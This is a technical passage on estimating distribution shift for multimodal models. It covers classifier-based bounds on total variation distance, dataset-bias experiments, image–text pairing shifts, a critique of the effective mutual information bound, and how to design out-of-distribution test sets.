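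Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Distance Approximation for Structured High-Dimensional Distributions via Learning*, cite the exact rate for the worst case. With N possible examples, telling P = Q apart from TV > ε takes a number of samples proportional to

N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) + N^(1/2)/ε².

N^(2/3) is about 10²⁰ for the 10-by-10 grid and more than 10¹⁵⁷ for a 28-by-28 grid, the size of a small handwritten-digit image. Estimating the distance is at least as hard as this yes-or-no test.

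The number of samples needed becomes manageable if the distributions have a known, simple form. For two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions in n dimensions, the same paper gives a method that estimates the TV distance to within ε, above or below, from a number of samples proportional to n²/ε². With 50 dimensions and ε = 0.05, n²/ε² is one million. For n independent yes-or-no features, the number of samples needed is proportional to only n/ε². Such two-sided estimates could be used in the error bound, but photos paired with questions don't follow any such simple form.

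TV distance can be hard to compute even when both distributions are fully known. *Algorithms and Hardness for Estimating Statistical Similarity* (Bhattacharyya, Gayen and colleagues, 2025) studies the overlap of two distributions, which is 1 − TV, and cites a proof that calculating it exactly is #P-hard even when all the features are independent. This means that no efficient algorithm for the exact calculation is likely to exist. Good approximations are possible when the features are independent, and the distance also has a simple upper limit, because the overall overlap is at least the product of the overlaps of the separate features. For ten independent features, each with a TV distance of 0.05, the overall distance is at most 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. This limit can fail if the features depend on one another.

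### Turning the bound into an estimate

Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, use an assumption about the form of the data to turn the classifier's lower bound into an estimate. They propose it as a "fidelity auditor", a check on how closely computer-generated data match real data. The best possible classifier has an error of exactly (1 − TV)/2, so the estimate is good when the classifier's error, R, is close to that value. If R is 2 percentage points higher, 1 − 2R is 0.04 below the true distance.

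If P and Q are both Gaussian, the best classifier checks whether a quadratic function of the features is above or below zero. Tao and colleagues therefore train a logistic classifier, which fits a weighted sum, on the features, their squares and their pairwise products. This classifier approaches the best one as the sample grows, at a speed that depends on a "low-noise" condition, which limits how many examples are almost equally likely under P and Q. As a result, large distances are easier to estimate than small ones.

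In simulations with Gaussian data, the average error of Tao and colleagues' estimate stayed at 0.002 or 0.003 as the number of dimensions rose from 2 to 12. A method that estimated the two densities separately had an average error of 0.008 in 2 dimensions and 0.115 in 8. When Tao and colleagues added noise to the data, their method's error rose to 0.494 at the highest noise level, about half the scale.

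The quadratic formula also grows quickly, from 1,326 terms for 50 features to 131,841 for 512, so a tester with a few thousand examples has to reduce the number of features first. Training a more flexible classifier on the same features is a useful check. If that classifier makes clearly fewer held-out errors, the quadratic estimate was too low.

### How far apart large image collections are

Liu and He applied the classifier procedure to image collections of the kind used to train multimodal models. Their main experiment used YFCC (100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr), CC (12 million image–text pairs from the internet) and DataComp (1 billion pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages). They took one million training images and 10,000 held-out images from each, ignored the text, and trained a network to identify which collection a single image came from. Before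 testing, they resized every image and cropped it to a square of the same size, so the network could not directly use an image's original size or shape.

| Who or what named the source | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard network, 27 million parameters | 84.7% |
| Very small network, 7,000 parameters | 72.4% |
| AlexNet, a network design from 2012 | 77.8% |
| Standard network, strongly blurred images | 78.1% |
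| Standard network, images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 68.4% |
| 20 machine-learning researchers, on average | 45.4% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

The researchers could browse labelled training images for as long as they liked and still did only somewhat better than chance. Using people as the classifier would have made the collections seem much closer than they are.

The formula 1 − 2R applies to two datasets, but three-way accuracy also puts lower bounds on the pairwise distances. An accuracy of 84.7% means the network's accuracies on the three collections add up to 2.54. With one collection, the highest possible sum is 1. Adding a second raises that maximum by at most the TV distance between the two, and adding a third raises it by at most the third's distance from either of the others. So the distances for any two of the three pairs add up to at least 1.54. Since no distance can exceed 1, every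 pair is at least 0.54 apart, and at least two of the three pairs are 0.77 or more apart.

Liu and He also compared ImageNet's validation set with the new test set that Recht and colleagues built. A classifier trained on only 8,000 images from each told them apart with 81.8% accuracy. The TV distance is therefore at least 0.636, so the TV bound would allow error to rise by at least 63.6 points. The actual drop in accuracy from the first set to the second was 11 to 14 points, which shows that two datasets can be easy to tell apart but differ only moderately in difficulty.

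### Differences in content or traces of resizing

Liu and He argue that their network relied on more than technical traces such as file compression. It remained accurate on blurred, noisy and recoloured images, and its internal features were somewhat useful for recognising objects. A linear classifier trained on those features classified 27.7% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 6.7% for one trained on features from a network with random weights.

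Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, dispute this interpretation. They point out that the three collections contain images of different original sizes. Resizing a small image leaves different traces from resizing a large one, and blur or noise need not remove them. To test this, they trained three networks on the same three collections, with accuracies of 84% to 87%, and then ran several experiments:

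- They gave the networks computer-generated textures with no recognisable content. Of 1,000 textures made at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 746 to 831 to DataComp. At 640 × 640, a common size in CC, they assigned 493 to 571 to CC.
- They shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels before enlarging it to the usual 224 × 224, to make the resizing traces more alike. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%.
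- They shrank each image, enlarged it again and kept only the difference from the original. Networks trained on these difference images reached 88% to 89%, more than on the images themselves.

These results show that resizing traces are enough to identify the source, but content may also contribute substantially. Shrinking an image also removes detail from its content, and the difference images still contain the outlines of objects. Liu and He's network was still 78.4% accurate on images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, although even heavy shrinking may leave some trace of the original size.

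To measure differences in content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a network trained without labels to produce similar features for different crops and recolourings of the same image. They grouped the images into three clusters by their features, without the source labels, and matched the clusters to the collections to maximise agreement. The agreement was 47%, compared with 33% by chance. The same method recovered 82% of the categories in CIFAR-10, so it can find groups when they are distinct. They conclude that the collections differ much less in content than the earlier accuracy suggested.

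But clustering also assigns images to sources, so its accuracy gives only another lower bound on the distance. It finds the main groups in the data, and two collections could differ greatly in content without falling into separate groups. Another experiment in the same paper shows how much clustering can miss. Saleknia and Sabokrou enlarged DataComp images with a program that adds plausible detail, and compared several ways of telling the enlarged images from the originals. The last column applies the formula for two datasets.

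| Method, starting from DINOv2 | Accuracy | Lower bound on TV |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the network's final stage | 95.4% | 0.91 |
| Linear classifier on fixed features | 76.6% | 0.53 |
| Comparison with the nearest labelled examples | 65.3% | 0.31 |
| Clustering | 50.0% | 0.00 |

The last row is a success for Saleknia and Sabokrou because the two sets show the same content, but it fails as a measure of TV distance because the true distance is about 0.9 or more.

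TV distance counts every difference between the datasets, including traces left by resizing. Whether those traces affect error depends on the model being tested, as with the cats and dogs whose images differed in one coloured pixel. A tester can at least exclude differences that the model never receives by applying the model's own resizing and cropping to both datasets before training the classifier. The tester can then resize both datasets again in the same way and repeat the measurement to see how much of the result may come from resizing traces.

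### Measuring in a model's feature space

Comparing features is often easier than comparing raw images. The tester passes both datasets through an encoder, such as the visual encoder of the model under test, and trains the classifier on the resulting lists of numbers. This takes less data and computation than training on pixels.

The TV distance between features is never more than the TV distance between the original inputs, because any event defined on the features, such as "the third number is above 2", is also an event about the inputs that produce them. A lower bound measured on features is therefore also a valid lower bound for the inputs. The features may lose some events, so the distance between them can be smaller.

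The choice of encoder can change the estimated distance a lot. Tao and colleagues trained an image generator on handwritten digits and estimated the distance between its output and real digits at three stages of training. They used ResNet18, a standard image network, to produce either 20 or 50 features, and also tried 35 random combinations.

| Features | After 100 rounds | After 300 rounds | After 500 rounds |
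|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 20 features | 0.342 | 0.153 | 0.148 |
| ResNet18, 50 features | 0.436 | 0.193 | 0.186 |
| 35 random combinations | 0.881 | 0.569 | 0.539 |

Every choice of encoder and method ranks the three stages in the expected order, but the estimates for the same images after 100 rounds range from 0.342 to 0.881. A tester can use such estimates to rank datasets if the encoder and method stay the same, but a distance of 0.34 means little unless the encoder is named.

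The distance between features can also be small even when a change affects the right answers. Suppose users photograph shopfronts and ask, "Is this shop open?" The encoder keeps the look of the shopfront but loses the small sign on the door that shows whether the shop is open. In training, 90% of the shops are open, and in use 40% are, with no other change. The features have the same distribution in training and in use, so the distance is zero. A model that relies on these features does best in training by always answering "yes", which gives it an error of 10% in training and 60% in use.

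This is a covariate shift in the images, because the sign always gave the right answer, but a concept shift in the features, because the same features now go with a different answer more often. If the tester also compared labels, the TV distance over features and answers together would be 0.5, which matches the rise in error. Feature distance without labels can therefore miss the part of a shift that the encoder cannot represent, and a model built on that encoder is likely to fail on the same part.

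### When the training data are secret

The classifier needs examples from both distributions. An outside tester who cannot get the training data, P, could use a public collection, P′, instead, but would then be measuring the distance from P′ to the test data, Q. The distance from P to Q is only guaranteed to be at least TV(P′, Q) − TV(P′, P). If P′ is 0.8 from the test data and 0.6 from the training data, the guaranteed distance is 0.2. The tester doesn't know TV(P′, P), and it could be high, judging by the large distances between YFCC, CC and DataComp.

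The best stand-in comes from the same source and was filtered in the same way. Liu and He's network often confused DataComp with LAION, another collection of web images. Both consist of Common Crawl images selected with CLIP for how well they match their captions. The network's four lowest accuracies in the 20 three-way comparisons were all on combinations that included both collections.

The developer could also run the comparison, without releasing any training data. The tester supplies a sample of test inputs, and the developer trains the classifier and reports its held-out errors. The tester then has to trust the developer's procedure or have an independent auditor run it. The scored test should not include inputs the developer has seen, since they could end up in later training data.

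For many purposes, though, the training distribution isn't needed. The TV bound holds for any distribution P on which the model's error is known, such as that of an earlier labelled test set. A hospital that measured a model's error on last year's scans can train a classifier to tell those scans from this year's. If the classifier succeeds, the old error rate was measured on a different distribution, and the scans it most confidently assigns to this year are a sensible place to look for the change. If it fails, the hospital still can't assume that the old error rate holds.

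## Separating shifts in images, in text and in their pairing

A classifier that distinguishes training data from test data can show that two sets of image–text pairs differ, but not whether the images changed, the texts changed, or the same images and texts are now paired differently. A tester can measure these changes separately, but the separate distances don't simply add up to the joint distance.

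### How the separate distances combine

Write V for the image and T for the text that comes with it, such as a question. For whole pairs,

TV(P, Q) ≤ TV(P_V, Q_V) + E_P[ TV(P_T|V, Q_T|V) ].

The first term is the distance between the images alone. The second takes one image at a time, compares the texts that go with it in training and in use, and averages the result over the training images. (An image that never occurs in use has no texts to compare and adds nothing.)

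The proof follows the earlier one for inputs and answers. We first give the training images the texts they would have in use, then replace the images. Extending the proof to whole examples adds a third term for changes in the right answer. As with features, the joint distance is never less than the image distance or the text distance.

The joint distance can be 1 even when the image and text distances are both 0. Suppose that, in both training and test data, half the photos show a bus and half show a tram, while half the questions ask what colour the bus is and half ask about the tram. If every question matches its photo in training and none does in testing, the two datasets have no image-question pairs in common, so the joint distance is 1.

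| Photo | Question about | Share in training | Share in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | Bus | 50% | 0% |
| Tram | Tram | 50% | 0% |
| Bus | Tram | 0% | 50% |
| Tram | Bus | 0% | 50% |

The distributions of photos and of questions are both unchanged, but no photo-question pair occurs in both datasets. In use, the right answer is always that the photo doesn't show the vehicle named in the question. A model that just names the colour of the vehicle in the photo would answer every question correctly in training and none correctly in use.

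A classifier trained only on the photos and another trained only on the questions will both perform at chance. Even a classifier that receives both inputs can fail. If each input is a single feature, +1 for a bus and −1 for a tram, a logistic classifier that only adds up the two features will do no better than chance, because each feature has the same distribution in both datasets. The classifier needs the product of the features, which is +1 for every training pair and −1 for every pair in use. The quadratic classifier of Tao and colleagues includes such products. A contrastive model's similarity score can play the same role as the product, so comparing scores between the two datasets is an easy way to check the pairing, although unfamiliar images can also change the scores.

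### Why the split depends on the order

A shift can't always be divided into a part due to the images and a part due to the text. In the invented photo collection, the share of night photos rises from 10% to 40%. Suppose users ask about 80% of night photos and 10% of daylight photos whether the street lighting works, both in training and in use.

| Photo and question | Share in training | Share in use |
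|---|---|---|
| Day, street lighting | 9% | 6% |
| Day, something else | 81% | 54% |
| Night, street lighting | 8% | 32% |
| Night, something else | 2% | 8% |

The joint distance is 0.3. If the split starts with the images, they account for all of it, because the questions asked about each kind of photo haven't changed. But questions about lighting have risen from 17% to 38% of the total, so the text distance is 0.21. If the split starts with the text, 0.21 comes from the text and about 0.15 from changes in which images go with each text. Both splits are correct. The second adds up to more than 0.3 because the formula gives only an upper limit on the joint distance.

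Here a change in the images is the better explanation, since users choose a question after taking a photo. That conclusion depends on knowing how the data arose, because the distances alone don't show which input caused the shift. A tester can avoid this problem by deliberately altering only one input, for instance by blurring the photos and keeping the questions.

### Effective mutual information

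Oh and colleagues try to trace a fall in an MLLM's performance to changes in images, in text and in their pairing. They measure performance by how strongly the model's response depends on the query, which consists of the image and text together.

Their measure builds on entropy, which expresses how unpredictable a response Y is: H(Y) = −Σ P(y) ln P(y). If n responses are equally likely, the entropy is ln n. Mutual information is the average fall in entropy from learning the query X:

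I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

If a model gives the same reply to every query, the mutual information between queries and replies is zero. Instruction tuning gives some reason to use mutual information, because it raises the average log-probability of the desired responses, which is a lower bound on the mutual information between queries and desired responses.

Mutual information is hard to compare across subjects. In an example from the paper, a model scores 2.0 on general queries and 1.0 on medical ones. The model need not be half as good at medicine, because medical answers may come from a narrower range and leave less information to convey. Oh and colleagues therefore subtract a baseline, the mutual information between the queries and the right responses. The result is the effective mutual information (EMI):

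EMI = I(query; model's response) − I(query; right response).

Suppose that each query has only one right answer, which is equally likely to be any of eight answers across the general queries and any of three across the medical ones. The baselines are then ln 8 = 2.08 and ln 3 = 1.10. EMI is therefore −0.08 on general queries and −0.10 on medical ones, so the model falls short by about the same amount on both.

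But EMI doesn't measure correctness. Suppose a model answers "no" whenever the right answer is "yes", and "yes" whenever it is "no". Its responses depend on the queries exactly as much as the right answers do, so its EMI is 0, the same as for a perfect model, even though its error is 100%. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that EMI measures only how relevant a response is to its query. A limit on the change in EMI therefore doesn't limit the shift gap.

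### The link to win rate

The case for EMI as a measure of quality depends on its link to the win rate, or how often a judge prefers the model's response. Oh and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, in which every response has a score and the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their scores. They take a response's score to be its log-probability under the true distribution of answers. Let PM be the average score of the model's responses minus that of the reference responses. Then

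EMI − PM = H(model's responses) − H(right responses) + D,

where D is the average KL divergence of the model's answers from the right ones, query by query. For a model whose answers closely follow the right distribution, EMI and PM are close. The paper puts the largest possible difference at δ + 4.4·δ^(1/8) when D is at most δ. Because of the eighth root, this is a weak guarantee: even a δ of 0.01 allows a difference of about 2.5 nats.

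PM can also be low when the win rate is high, because a few very bad responses can lower an average a lot, while each counts as only one loss in the win rate. For example, a model that scores 1 above the reference on 90% of queries and 20 below it on the rest has a win rate of 90% and a PM of −1.1. A judge such as GPT-4 also may not score responses by their log-probability. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether EMI follows the win rate in practice.

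### The two bounds

Oh and colleagues give two upper bounds on the EMI difference, which is EMI on the training distribution minus EMI on the test distribution. The simple bound is

Ĥ · ( √JS(P_V, Q_V) + √JS(P_T, Q_T) ) + 8·(δ_P + δ_Q)^¼.

The general bound adds three terms, two for the pairing and one for the right answers.

| Term | What it measures | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ĥ·√JS(P_V, Q_V) | Change in the images alone | Both |
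| Ĥ·√JS(P_T, Q_T) | Change in the texts alone | Both |
| Ĥ·√J(T given V) | Change in the texts that go with an image | General |
| Ĥ·√J(V given T) | Change in the images that go with a text | General |
| 4·E_P[ JS(right answers given the query)^¼ ] | Concept shift | General |
| 8·(δ_P + δ_Q)^¼ | Difference between the model's overall mix of responses and the right mix, on P and on Q | Both |

J is the average over P of the JS divergence between two conditional distributions, plus the average of the same divergence over Q. Ĥ is the maximum, over all queries, of the entropy of the right answer plus the entropy of the model's answer.

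The terms with Ĥ arise because some queries have less predictable answers than others. If such queries become more common, the average entropy changes, but by no more than the largest entropy times the TV distance, as with any bounded loss. The last term doesn't measure a shift. If δ_P and δ_Q add up to only 0.01, it is about 2.5 nats, even when P and Q are identical and the EMI difference is zero.

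Neither bound holds in general as stated. Suppose a model answers every training query correctly, so its EMI on P is 0. It is then used on 10,000 equally likely queries, each with a different right answer, and replies "I don't know" to all of them. Its mutual information is 0 and the baseline is ln 10,000, so the EMI difference is about 9.2. Ĥ is zero because each query has one right answer and one model response, and the right answers follow the same rule as in training, so only the last term of each bound remains. Since δ_P is 0 and δ_Q need not exceed ln 2, that term is at most 7.3, which is less than the EMI difference.

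The mistake is in a lemma that limits the difference between two entropies to 4·JS^¼, which never exceeds 3.7. Entropy has no such ceiling, since it is ln n for n equally likely answers. The limit on the difference between EMI and PM relies on the same lemma. Leaving this step out gives a valid form of the simple bound:

EMI difference ≤ (h_right + h_model) · TV(P_X, Q_X) + G_P + G_Q.

The two h values are the largest entropies that the correct answer and the model's answer have for any single query, and the distance is between whole queries. G_P and G_Q are the gaps between the entropy of the model's overall mix of responses and the entropy of the correct mix. In the "I don't know" example, G_Q is 9.2 and every other term is zero, so this version gives exactly the right value. But estimating G_Q requires correct answers from Q.

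### Which shifts the simple bound covers

The simple bound assumes that the shift doesn't change the texts paired with each image, the images paired with each text, or the right answers to each query. The first two assumptions together rule out most shifts.

If the distribution of texts given each image stays the same, the probability of a pair changes by the same factor as the probability of its image, so Q(v, t)/P(v, t) = Q(v)/P(v). If the distribution of images given each text also stays the same, this ratio equals Q(t)/P(t) too. Two images that share a text must then have become more or less common by the same factor, and so must two texts that share an image. The ratio is therefore constant along any chain of such links. If the links connect the whole collection, the ratio is 1 everywhere and there is no shift. One question that users ask about every kind of photo, such as "What is in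 this photo?", is enough to connect the collection.

The assumptions do allow a change in the proportions of groups that share no images or texts. For example, a collection might contain road photos with questions about traffic and X-rays with questions about fractures. If the share of X-rays rises from 10% to 40%, the share of fracture questions must rise with it. The TV distance is then 0.3 for the images, the texts and the pairs. Under these assumptions, the image and text distances are always equal, and so are the two JS divergences. Images and texts therefore cannot shift separately, although Oh and colleagues present image-only and text-only shifts as special cases of the simple bound.

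The X-ray example also shows that the simple bound counts the same shift twice. The JS divergence is 0.063 for the images and 0.063 for the texts, so the bound multiplies Ĥ by 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. An earlier step in the proof uses the divergence between whole queries, which is also 0.063, so its multiplier is √(2 × 0.063), or about 0.36. With the TV distance, the multiplier is 0.3.

A tester would need the general bound, with its faulty step repaired, for image-only and text-only shifts. The bound's pairing terms are hard to estimate because they compare the texts that go with the same image in two datasets, and most photos occur only once.

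### Four models under 61 shifts

Oh and colleagues tested the simple bound and the link to win rate on four open models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT. The in-distribution data were 90 queries from LLaVA-Bench COCO, which resemble the models' instruction-tuning data.

The synthetic shifts blurred the photos or overlaid frost, each at three strengths, and added typing errors to the text or replaced words with synonyms, each at two strengths. Including the unaltered versions, there were 7 sets of images and 5 sets of texts, which made 35 combinations, 34 of them out-of-distribution. The natural shifts used photos from a second benchmark, LLaVA-Bench in-the-wild, divided into three levels by how far their features were from those of the original data. GPT-4 also translated the questions into six languages. These changes gave 27 more shifts. Of the 61 shifts,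 19 were meant to change only the images or only the text, so the simple bound doesn't cover them.

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and judged the responses, working from written descriptions of the photos. The models performed worse as the shifts became more severe, and worse still when both the image and the text changed.

To estimate mutual information, the researchers encoded each image with CLIP and each text with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual text encoder. They represented each query by the average of its image and text encodings, then trained an estimator called CLUB to predict the response's encoding from the query's. CLUB estimates mutual information as the average log-probability of each response given its own query, minus the average over all combinations of queries and responses. The table shows the Spearman correlation between EMI and win rate, where 1 means that both rank the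 shifts in the same order.

| Model | 34 synthetic shifts | 27 natural shifts |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.794 | 0.610 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.652 | 0.720 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 0.738 | 0.593 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 13B | 0.726 | 0.457 |

EMI was also faster than using GPT-4o as the judge. Training the estimator took 11 minutes and scoring the four models' responses to the 90 queries took another 15 seconds, while GPT-4o took 33 minutes to score them.

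The choice of encoder made a large difference. With CLUB, the correlations on natural shifts rose to between 0.817 and 0.910 when an MLLM encoded each image and question together. This may be because a joint encoding keeps information about the pairing that averaging two separate encodings loses. But the gain wasn't consistent across the other three estimators, and the lowest correlation among all combinations of estimator, encoder and model was 0.269.

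The simple bound's Pearson correlation with the measured EMI difference was 0.746 over the synthetic shifts and 0.565 over the natural ones. With other estimators and encoders, the correlation for natural shifts ranged from 0.273 to 0.659. Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so it cannot show that a bound is tight, or even true, though Oh and colleagues take these results as support for the theorem. If the measured differences were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, bounds of 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 would correlate perfectly with them but be too loose to be useful. Bounds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 would also correlate perfectly, and all three would be false. A proper check would count how often the measured difference exceeds the bound, and report how many times larger the bound is when it holds.

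Another problem is that the JS divergence estimate compares only the covariance matrices of the features, so two datasets with the same matrix get a divergence of zero even if they differ in other ways. If the estimate is too low, the calculated "upper bound" may be too low as well.

The correlations do support a more modest use, ranking shifts by how much they are likely to hurt performance. Oh and colleagues also tried leaving out the last term of the bound, the one that requires correct answers, and still found a moderate correlation with the EMI difference. The evidence is limited, even with 61 shifts and four models, because the synthetic shifts all reuse the same queries, and with 90 queries a win rate near 50% has a sampling error of about 10 points either way. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so anyone ranking shifts this way for a current model should first check the ranking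 against some directly scored responses.

### Image and text mismatch in zero-shot classification

Zero-shot prediction is the use of a contrastive model to classify images from text prompts alone, with no labelled examples of the task. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, compare it with an ideal classifier that predicts the label directly from the image. In their account, the zero-shot model first works out which captions suit the image and then which label suits each caption. Its squared error relative to the ideal classifier has three sources:

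- Residual dependence is what the image reveals about the label beyond what its caption does. A caption such as "our garden in May" doesn't identify the flower in the photo.
- Prompt bias is the difference between the labels that the prompts associate with a caption and the labels that really go with it.
- Estimation error comes from having a limited number of pretraining pairs and prompts.

An image shift affects the third source because the theory first bounds the estimation error on pretraining images and must then extend that bound to the task's images. Mehta and Harchaoui name two standard ways to do this, which match the two kinds of error bound described earlier. The first multiplies e, the average squared error on pretraining images, by K, the largest ratio of an image's density in the task to its density in pretraining. The second adds to e the product of M, the largest possible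 squared error, and the TV distance between the two image distributions.

For the day and night photos, K is 4, the TV distance is 0.3, and we assume M is 1. If e is 0.01, the density ratio gives a limit of 0.04 and the TV distance gives 0.31. If e is 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 0.5. More pretraining data can bring the density-ratio limit close to zero, but the TV limit never falls below 0.3. For images of a kind that never occurred in pretraining, only the TV limit applies.

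One of the two estimation methods that the paper analyses has a separate term for text mismatch, the chi-square divergence between the texts of the prompts and the pretraining captions. It equals the average of (r − 1)² over the captions, where r is a text's probability among the prompts divided by its probability among the captions. Texts that were rare among the captions can make it very large, and the theory assumes that every prompt could have been a caption.

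The theory has no term for a change in pairing because it assumes that a given image has the same captions in pretraining and in the task. Under that assumption, the total-variation distance between the pretraining and task distributions of image–caption pairs equals the distance between their image distributions.

The paper's experiments show that changing the text alone can greatly affect accuracy. On sets of 50 ImageNet classes, Mehta and Harchaoui compared 18 standard prompt templates with real captions of images from each class. The captions did better once there were about 10 per class, and with enough of them one CLIP model gained almost 15 points of accuracy. On a dataset of textures, prompts written by a language model raised top-five accuracy by nearly 20 points for two models. For flowers, however, a single standard template often did better than the generated prompts. Tests of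 an image shift should therefore keep the prompts fixed, or part of the measured change may come from the text.

In few-shot learning, the user instead trains a simple classifier on the model's features, using a small labelled set. The theory for it often makes a stronger assumption about images. Mehta and Harchaoui describe a common approach that treats the label as a hidden variable behind the pretraining data and assumes that images have the same distribution in pretraining and in the task. Guarantees that rely on this assumption do not cover a shift in images. For a model pretrained on web images and tested on CIFAR-10, the assumption would require CIFAR-10's images to have the same distribution as images on the internet.

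### Planning for the worst case within set limits

Developers can also decide in advance how far each input might shift, and train the model to keep its error low under the worst shift within those limits. Yang and Ma (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Multimodal Machine Learning*, set a separate limit for each kind of input, expressed as a chi-square divergence from its training distribution. With a limit r_V for images and r_T for text, the combined limit is

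C = r_V + r_T + 2·|γ|·√(r_V·r_T),

where γ describes how far the two shifts tend to occur together. The worst-case error is then the average error on P plus √C times the standard deviation of the error.

For the day and night photos, the chi-square divergence is 0.3²/0.9 + 0.3²/0.1 = 1. If a model is wrong on 7% of training examples, its per-example error has a standard deviation of √(0.07 × 0.93), or about 0.255. With r_V = 1 and no text shift, the model's worst-case error is 7% + 25.5% = 32.5%, compared with 37% from the TV bound. Allowing text shift as well, with a limit of 0.25, raises the worst-case error from 32.5% to 35.5% if γ is 0 and to about 41% if γ is 0.5.

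The combined limit is an approximation that leaves out products of the separate shifts. If images and text are independent, the exact value is r_V + r_T + r_V·r_T, which is 1.5 in this example instead of 1.25. The worst-case error is then 38%, so the error can exceed the earlier limit of 35.5%. For small shifts the difference is negligible.

Yang and Ma also assume that the right answers don't change and that the dependence between the inputs, which they describe with a function called a copula, stays the same. The second assumption fails in the bus and tram example, although photos and questions each keep their distribution. Both limits could therefore be zero, and the formula would then predict no rise in error for a model that goes from always right to always wrong.

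The tests on real data used a small two-layer network, trained on earlier data and tested on later data. Compared with ordinary training, training for the worst case raised median accuracy from 58.0% to 58.5% on news articles and from 60.3% to 61.5% on hospital records, but the interquartile ranges overlapped on both datasets. Only the hospital records included images.

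## Choosing test data that differ from what the model was trained on

A robustness test measures a model's error only under the shifts present in its examples. Low error on blurred photos, for instance, is little evidence that the model will answer questions in German correctly. Testers therefore identify the change they expect in use and look for labelled examples that differ from the training data in that way and as little as possible in others.

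### Naming the shift

Before collecting test data, it helps to write down which training stage counts as P, what is expected to change, and what is expected to stay the same. A hospital about to replace its scanner might write that the images will change but the patients, the questions and the right answers will not. That rules out a public set of scans from another country, because the patients would differ too.

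If both the images and the text will change, the tester needs examples of each change alone and of both together. Suppose a model answers English questions about daylight street photos, and its developer wants it to handle night photos and German questions too. The tester then needs night photos with English questions, daylight photos with German questions, and night photos with German questions.

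| | English questions | German questions |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight photos | 6% | 9% |
| Night photos | 12% | 22% |

Night photos alone add 6 points of error and German questions alone add 3, but the two together add 16. Someone who tested each change separately and added the two increases would expect an error of 15%, which is 7 points too low. The German questions should be translations of the English ones about the same photos, so that only the language differs within a row.

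### Natural, synthetic and specialist data

Natural test data are real examples from another source, such as photos from a different city or drawings instead of photographs. They contain changes that nobody would have thought to simulate, but several changes usually occur at once. For instance, wildlife photos from a new camera site differ from the old ones in background, lighting and the mix of animals, so a drop in accuracy doesn't show which change caused it.

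Testers can create synthetic data by altering existing examples, for instance by blurring photos or adding typing errors to questions. They can change one thing at a time, increase its strength in steps and compare each altered example with its original. However, these alterations can be unrealistic. A uniform blur differs from the effect of a dirty lens, and a model that copes with one may fail on the other.

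Strong alterations can also change the right answer. If heavy blur hides the only pedestrian, the right answer to "Is anyone on the crossing?" changes from "yes" to "I can't tell". The tester should therefore have people answer a sample of questions at each strength and drop any strength at which they can't recover the original answer.

Specialist data, such as tissue slides or diagrams of molecules, are further from ordinary web photos. They are useful for testing a model that will do specialist work, but interpreting them takes knowledge that most people lack, so a poor score may come from unfamiliar images, a hard task, or both.

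### Keeping difficulty apart from shift

Changing the task can lower accuracy far more than changing the images. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o about photos they classed as in-distribution. It judged correctly whether an object was present in 95% of cases but counted the objects correctly in only 48%. On the photos they classed as furthest out of distribution, it judged presence correctly in 76% of cases. A tester who compared presence questions on the first set with counting questions on the second would find a drop of 59 points, mostly because the question had changed.

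The prompt also affects accuracy. When Lin and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning, Gemini's accuracy on the hardest photos rose by 10 points, while GPT-4o's accuracy on the in-distribution photos fell by 14. Both sides of a comparison therefore need the same prompt wording, answer format and scoring rule.

The old and new test sets also need labels of the same quality. If 3% of the old labels and 8% of the new ones are wrong, a perfect model's accuracy will seem to fall by 5 percentage points.

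Even with all of this fixed, the new examples may be harder. One check is to have qualified people answer both sets, which for X-rays means radiologists. Another is to train a model on examples from Q and measure its error on new examples from Q. Suppose the model under test has an error of 7% on P and 25% on Q, and the model trained on Q still has an error of 20% on Q. Most of the 18-point rise would then probably remain even if the tested model had been trained on Q. The rise is still a real shift gap, and users will encounter these errors, but more varied training data may not remove them.

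### When the training data already contain the test

Many standard OOD test sets date from when researchers trained image classifiers on ImageNet, which is mostly photographs. Sketches and paintings were new to those classifiers. Web-scale training sets contain plenty of both, so a high score on sketches may show only that the model has seen many sketches.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested this explanation in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2024), using LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image–text pairs from the web. For each image in several OOD test sets, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and removed every LAION image that was even more similar to the test image. They then trained CLIP on the rest, so it had no closer examples to learn from than an ImageNet classifier has.

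When CLIP was trained without images that closely matched the test sets, its accuracy fell on some of them but stayed high overall. The researchers concluded that close matches in the training data could not explain most of CLIP's robustness. They also tried removing the images least similar to the test sets. A model trained on the remaining 100 million or so images, a quarter of LAION-400M, matched CLIP's original OOD performance.

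In a 2025 paper, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan and many of the same colleagues removed a whole style from the training data. They sorted LAION images into natural photos and renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and set aside the ambiguous ones, which left about 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. CLIP models trained only on the natural images did much worse on renditions than models that had trained on some. The researchers concluded that web-scale training creates an illusion of OOD generalisation, a much less favourable conclusion than their earlier one.

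The results are compatible because the two studies removed different things. In the first, a sketch of a horse stayed in the training data as long as it wasn't too close to any test image, so the model could still learn what sketches look like. In the second, the model had almost no sketches to learn from. CLIP seems to perform well without the examples closest to the test images, but not without examples of their style. Removing duplicates therefore supports a claim about new images in a familiar style, but not about images in an unfamiliar one.

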